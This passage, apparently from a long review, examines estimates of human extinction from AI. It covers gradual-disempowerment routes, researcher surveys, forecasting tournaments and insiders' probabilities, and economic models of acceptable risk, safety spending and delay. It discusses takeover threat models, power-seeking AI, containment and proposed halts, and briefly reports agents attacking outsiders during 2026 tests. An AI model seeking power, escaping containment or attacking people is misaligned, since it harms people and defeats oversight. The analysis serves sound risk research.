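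For this to lead to extinction, people would also have to lose the property rights and political power that now protect their land, and have no access to cheap synthetic food. Even then, high food prices would not starve the many subsistence farmers who buy very little, so somebody would have to take their land too. The machines would also have to keep running as the last human workers died. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls extinction a plausible result but doesn't show that these steps would happen.

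*Why do we need social singularity?* argues more generally that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the people who would organise against it. Beliefs about AI can also change events before AI does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. If millions of people came to expect that AI would make them powerless, they might force governments to stop it while they still had power. But resistance can fail, and the paper also says AI could cause serious social conflict, which has its own dangers. Its argument is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a much weaker reason to think they would end up safe.

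Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, which she calls "accumulative" risk, as opposed to a single decisive catastrophe such as a takeover. Many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, would gradually weaken society until some shock caused an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

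A society whose people trust neither the news nor their government would plausibly handle a crisis badly. It is harder to say how much of this damage a society could take before it collapses, and Kasirzadeh leaves identifying the critical thresholds to other work. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching collapse or just going through a bad decade.

A collapse would not by itself be extinction either. If power grids and supply chains failed, AI that depended on them would fail too, and the survivors would face hunger and disease rather than an intelligent opponent. Some communities would probably survive, as they might after a nuclear war. A collapse could end the species only if something later reached the survivors everywhere, or if machines could already run without people when it happened.

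Sparing people would take few resources, but this offers them little protection on these slow routes. Christiano's argument applies only if an AI, or a group of AIs, has enough control to decide that people should live. If thousands of competing companies use AI and none controls the whole economy, a company that left its land to farmers could lose business to one that built on its own land, even if every AI involved would slightly prefer people to survive. A law could protect farmland from all the companies at once, but people would have to pass and enforce it before they lost their influence over governments.

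## Surveys and forecasts of extinction from AI

Surveys usually ask for one overall probability of extinction from AI, which combines every step from building the AI to the death of the last person. Someone who answers 5% may think that killing everyone is nearly impossible, or that it would be easy for a kind of AI nobody is likely to build. People who agree about what an AI in control would do may still give different answers because they disagree about whether any AI will ever take control.

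### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known survey took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most of them answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

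| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second question is narrower than the first, because AI could also cause extinction without anyone losing control of it, for example if people used it to design weapons. A narrower event can't be more probable, yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. The shares in the last column differ much less, and the gap between 47% and 51% could be due to chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

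AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey that the result is robust because four wordings gave similar answers. The fourth, which everyone saw, was about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%. This is good evidence against the idea that one badly worded question produced the result. But all four wordings let people count outcomes other than extinction, so the agreement doesn't show how much of the 5% is for extinction itself.

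Forecasts of timing give another reason to treat extinction estimates with caution. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. If a change of wording can move a date by about 70 years, small differences between extinction estimates probably mean very little.

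Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the survey's framing. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that instead used an open question to ask more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Existential threats were not a main concern. The two results are compatible, because people can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something they expect to happen. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers considered the spread of false information worthy of substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

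Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale.) People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so a link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that learning more would make researchers worry more.

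### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separated extinction from other disasters. From June to October 2022, it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. In a post on the results, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI:

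| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is uncertain because only 29 AI experts answered the question. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'.

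The two groups were closer on how likely an AI catastrophe was to cause extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This calculation is rough because a ratio of medians may not match any one person's view, but it suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

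The forecasters worked in teams and wrote down their arguments. Those who doubted extinction said that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to devote great resources to killing the millions of people in remote places. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might invent new weapons, improve itself until it found a method, or make Earth uninhabitable while changing it for its own purposes, and that it might need to succeed only once. The doubters' case resembles RAND's later analysis and shares its weakness, which is that a hotter or colder planet would affect remote places too.

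Forecasters can't be rewarded now for being right about 2100, so the Institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards them for predicting what the other participants will say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. That could be evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, which helps them guess each other's answers.

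Despite the low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce different extinction risks.

A follow-up survey came closest to covering the consequences of transformative AI, which it defined as AI that raises the world's yearly output more than 15% above its previous peak. If such AI exists by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 3% and 5%. Without that condition, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% by 2100, and the same experts 2%. So the superforecasters thought transformative AI would make extinction at least four times as likely, but still very unlikely. These figures are weak evidence of whether respondents thought the AI could kill everyone, because someone who thought it easily could but almost certainly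 wouldn't might also answer 1%.

### Who answers, and what they count

Answers can depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people at a Harvard event with the researchers who answered the first of the 2023 questions. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The audience's mean was 50.5% before the event began. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led some people to assume that no government would intervene.

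Public polls seldom ask people to estimate the risk as a percentage. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Of the respondents, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. Some respondents evidently expected people to lose control of AI but survive. We can't convert "somewhat likely" into a number, because people may use the phrase for a 10% risk when the outcome is terrible enough.

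The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a recent round asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about one that AI directly causes. Repeated surveys are a good way to track changes in opinion, but these forecasts give only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If the 2022 ratios still hold, extinction would account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the forecast probability.

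*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a narrower forecast from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In March 2026, they gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. The AI figure matches the estimate from the tournament's AI experts, although "nearly extinct" again includes some survivors.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question as the 2023 survey worded it. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this subject, so their answers are poor evidence of anything beyond what people have already said.

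### Hubinger's statement and the reaction

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the reply in full. Hubinger said he and others believed AI "could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

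The word "it" leaves some doubt about whether Hubinger meant that AI would kill everyone or only that it would be able to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) took the figure as the odds of extinction. This reading is more natural, because someone so worried would presumably put the chance of AI merely being able to kill everyone much higher than 10%. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote more broadly that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

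Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the tournament's, especially per year. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while the 3% over 78 years given by the tournament's AI experts averages about 0.04% a year. Hubinger had seen four more years of progress than they had, as well as models that outsiders hadn't seen.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates from other insiders in a note. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't sensibly be averaged with Hubinger's estimate, because Irving's has no time limit and Williams's is conditional.

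Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as a public relations blunder, or as marketing by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. Critics also repeated the familiar claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value and to attract regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen answered that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months.

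A sincere estimate can still be inaccurate, however. People who join a safety team usually think the danger is serious before they arrive, and they spend their days with others who agree, which is a reason to discount their estimates. But their estimates also deserve to be taken seriously, because they have better information than almost anyone else about what the newest models do. Nobody knows how to weigh these two considerations against each other.

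Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. People inside an AI company can say 10% to mean that they are very unsure. The difference between 10% and 15% is therefore meaningless, but guesses can still show clear disagreements, such as Hinton's with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

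Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, avoided giving a number. He expected people to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, in which case "most people could die". That outcome would not count as extinction, and it is consistent with his earlier argument that an AI might spare some or all of humanity.

Researchers in general may also have become more cautious. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the real change in opinion could be larger or smaller.

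### Multiplying the steps

Some people build up an estimate from separate steps instead of guessing the total. The researcher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070. His first four steps, which the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list, were roughly these:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
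| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than attractive AI that sometimes does | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = about 14%

A trillion dollars of damage is very far from extinction. After two more steps in his argument, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction. He later raised this estimate to more than 10%.

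Yudkowsky criticises this method as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher. Yudkowsky also argues that people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%, and that they overlook other routes to the same result.

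These are real dangers, but the arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Listing the steps also makes disagreement more useful, because readers can see how changing one probability affects the result, which they can't do with a gut feeling of 14%. For example, a reader who thinks Carlsmith's 40% should be 80% can see that the first four steps would then give 27%.

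Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They consider the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research that would make it so;
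- powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances that each one saves people after the earlier ones have failed, then

chance of destruction = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*)

If four forms of protection each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 41%, so someone who is only fairly pessimistic about each form of protection should be very worried about the overall risk.

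Dependence between the steps can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that bans and detection both need governments to cooperate, and that there is an even chance that they will. If they do, a ban and detection each have a 90% chance of working. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. Either one, looked at separately, still has a 50% chance. But the chance that both fail is

½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.9) = 41%

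Treating the ban and detection as independent would have given a 25% chance that both fail. That assumes detection still has a 50% chance of working after a ban has failed, but the failure is itself a sign that governments aren't cooperating, and the correct figure is 18%. With the other two protections at 50%, this correction raises the chance of destruction from about 6% to about 10%. Dependence could instead bring the total below 6% if a failed ban frightened governments into much stricter monitoring.

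The four stories also leave out the possibility that a powerful AI tries to kill everyone but fails to reach some people, as RAND's researchers expected in most of their scenarios. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that an AI that failed at this was not extremely powerful. That would be consistent, but it would make their first premise much harder to satisfy, and an AI could then transform society without counting as extremely powerful.

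### Track records

Past accuracy is one way to choose between forecasters, and both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

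The two groups had almost the same accuracy across all 38 questions that the Institute could score, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the results don't establish that the experts, and people like Hubinger, are right about extinction too.

Forecasters may also have reasons other than underestimating the speed of AI for giving low estimates of extinction. The follow-up survey allows a rough correction for underestimating speed. When superforecasters assumed that transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, still well below what the AI experts gave without that assumption. If the AI arrives decades before 2070, there is more time for something to go wrong, so the superforecasters' 3% figure for 2200 may be a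 better guide. The remaining disagreement is about whether the AI would attack people and whether it could kill them all, which benchmarks don't measure.

Waiting won't settle the matter either. Suppose someone thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are equally likely to be correct. If people are still alive in 2100, the probability that the superforecasters were right rises from 50% to

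0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

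## Economic models of whether to build such systems

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that if an AI system could kill everyone and nobody knows how likely that is, its builders should have to explain why it would be safe. This rule leaves open how much proof is enough. No developer can show that the risk is zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk the benefits would justify. Several economists have tried to calculate this.

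### Expected deaths and their value in money

A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. This calculation treats a 1% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 1% of people. Many people would disagree, because humanity could recover from 82 million deaths but not from extinction. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born and anyone whose life AI might save.

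Economists often express such risks in money. US government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, which isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

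The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that this $100,000 is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. The sum assumes people would pay for a large reduction in risk at the same rate as for a tiny one, although they would run out of money. It also uses a US value for a life. For all 8.2 billion people, it would come to $820 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output. It is therefore a poor guide to what the world could pay, but it shows that a 1% risk is enormous by the standards US agencies apply to roads and pollution.

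### Wealth against survival

Neither sum includes the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. After *T* years,

consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.10 × *T*)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × *T*)

To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors live at the new level for ever. People should go on using the AI until

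value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. It rises as they get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and extra years matter more.

How fast well-being rises with consumption depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether that person is rich or poor, and well-being has no upper limit. If γ is 2, then with Jones's figures the well-being from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Well-being is then 6 at today's average and 6.9 for someone who consumes ten times as much, and it can never exceed 7.

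| γ | Best time to use the AI | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5, already below 6, and people should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so no one can use the model to decide whether to build AI.

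The model does help explain why people disagree. With γ at 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and has a lot to gain from growth. An American with twice the average consumption values it at 13 years and should refuse the risk at once. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so they might reasonably accept more risk than these figures suggest, but only if they get a share of the new wealth, which the model assumes.

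### Longer lives

Jones also modelled a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or brings lasting benefits. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being if AI goes well)

In some versions, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
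|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if living standards otherwise stayed the same. But in Jones's model, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

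Longer lives would justify much more risk than higher incomes. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and people also have a 1% chance of dying each year. At these rates, an endless stream of good years is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years today. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 years, which alone would justify an extinction risk of about 25%, even if nobody got any richer.

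The strongest economic case for taking the risk rests on medicine, and it depends on whether people could get the same medical advances more safely. If less dangerous AI could find most of the cures, the more dangerous kind would add mainly wealth, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few per cent. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which is close to the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth when γ is 2.

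### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limit

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far lower limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*1), that it takes over (*p*2), that its aims are harmful from the start (*p*3), and that its aims start out good but it can't correct them later (*p*4). The probability of doom is then

*p*1 × *p*2 × [*p*3 + (1 − *p*3) × *p*4]

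With illustrative values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%, this comes to about 11%. The *p*4 term covers dangers that appear only after a takeover, such as an AI continuing to release a pollutant after people discover it is deadly.

Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% growth under a friendly AI. If people discount the future by 3% a year, they should accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction when γ is 1, but only about a 1 in 100,000 risk when γ is 2.

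Jones's limits with the same γ are thousands of times higher, and most of the difference comes from one assumption. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, γ = 2 makes well-being equal to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results match a starting value of about 47,000, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars rather than a multiple of that minimum. At that level people already have 99.998% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could give them, so AI can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Starting from *c* = 7, which gives the same ratio as Jones's model, raises the acceptable risk to about 8%. The 1 in 100,000 figure is therefore weak support for refusing nearly all risk.

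They also calculate how much people would give up to remove the danger. Even with γ at 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. People could accept such a large cut because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, which would bring them back to today's living standards after about seven years.

### If people live but lose control

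Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, but their calculations treat the victims as dead. The answer changes if people survive under AI rule. Let *k* be how good their lives would be compared with lives in a world without such AI, where 1 means equally good and 0 means no better than death. The gamble is worth taking while

(1 − risk) × well-being if AI goes well + risk × *k* × well-being without AI

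is greater than well-being without AI. For Jones's case of infinite wealth with γ at 2, this gives:

| Life after losing control | *k* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as life without AI | 0.9 | 43% |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 13% |
| No better than death | 0 | 7% |
| As bad as life without AI is good | −1 | 4% |

Someone who expects a comfortable captivity could thus accept six times as much risk as someone who expects extinction. But these models measure well-being by consumption, so they would count rich people as fully well off even if they had no say in anything. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake should choose a lower *k*. A single probability of "existential catastrophe" is therefore a poor input for such a calculation.

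### Deaths caused by delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, a 16-month delay would lead to as many deaths as the expected toll from a 1% risk of extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, considering only the interests of people alive today.

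Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people could expect 42 more years on average, but in 97 cases out of 100 everyone would die immediately. An average like that is a poor reason to accept the gamble, since most people would not bet their lives on a coin flip for twice as many years, as Bostrom himself observes. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

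Most of the paper is about when to build superintelligence. In the basic version, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as safety research during that year lowers the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who would die in the meantime. The middle column below gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a risk that falls by a tenth each year:

| Risk if launched now | Best delay in Bostrom's model | Best delay with the current death rate |
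|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | About 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | About 24 years |

Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. For people to have 40 years left on average, one in 40, or 205 million people, must die every year. That is more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are not close to death. The right-hand column shows the delays that the same formula gives with the actual rate of about 0.76%. These delays are too long, especially the longer ones, since death rates will rise as today's population ages. But for a 20% risk, the best delay is probably years rather than months.

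Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before using it widely. For this to work, researchers would have to keep a dangerous system contained while they studied it. In July 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests at both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, which is a reason to doubt that researchers could contain one. The developer would also have to stop just when it had the most to gain from going ahead.

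### Counting people not yet born

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view. If future generations count as much as the present one, extinction is far worse than 8.2 billion deaths. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, even another 10,000 years of humanity would add 1.3 trillion people, so a 1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 13 billion lives.

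In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk, even for infinite wealth, falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the yearly discount rate changes from 1% to −0.45%, and it approaches zero as the future counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

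That surprising result depends on assuming that nobody would ever find the cures without taking the gamble. Jones gives a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Someone who counts everyone equally should then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it and slower research would find the same cures after a century. Waiting would then lose only about 0.005% of all the life to come, so almost no extra risk of extinction would be worth taking to get the cures sooner.

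For someone who gives weight to future people, the main reason to build such systems quickly is that something else might end humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from AI against these other dangers, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity and that selfish actors should accept more. This matters because the people who decide may care mainly about their own lives or companies.

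### How much to spend on safety

So far the risk has been something people can only accept or refuse, or wait for others to reduce. Jones's later paper lets them pay to lower it. They should go on spending until the last dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. As a rough rule,

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

"Effectiveness" here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which multiply to 1.8%.

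The full model also includes diminishing returns to safety spending. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, that would be more than $4 trillion a year.

Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was too small or the spending did too little. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount would be zero. Adding one future generation as large as today's population raises the best amount in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

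The case for spending more on AI safety than people do now seems strong, since even 1% of American GDP would be nearly $300 billion a year. But the simulations can't show that safety researchers could use trillions of dollars well. Few people do this research, and a company might label ordinary product testing as safety work to collect the money.

### Proposals to halt, limit or continue

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, opposes shutting AI development down. He argued in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and they do, and that they shouldn't give those benefits up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would instead reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for pandemics and invest in AI safety research. These measures would be useful even if AI never threatened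 anyone. But Jones's models weight the benefits heavily, and in some of them a 5% risk is still too high. Vermeer's measures also address known dangers, and a capable AI might find others.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, want an international halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to escape human control, which they think would probably end in extinction. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous development anywhere. Governments would then halt development, possibly for decades, until researchers could justify resuming it. Even someone who opposes a halt now could support building the Off Switch.

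Barnett and Scher admit that their plan would be hard to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Bostrom also warns that countries might cheat on a pause in secret, or that enforcing it might require a very intrusive state. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving, and AI could then advance suddenly when the pause ended. These are serious objections to a badly enforced pause, but they are weaker against one that also covers chips and research.

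In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. An American law would not stop developers in other countries unless their governments passed similar laws.

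On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Companies would raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay under the limit while building a much more dangerous system.

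The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair criticism of models limited to whether to accept a given risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listed Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

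*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay, given how close the leading companies are to one another. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

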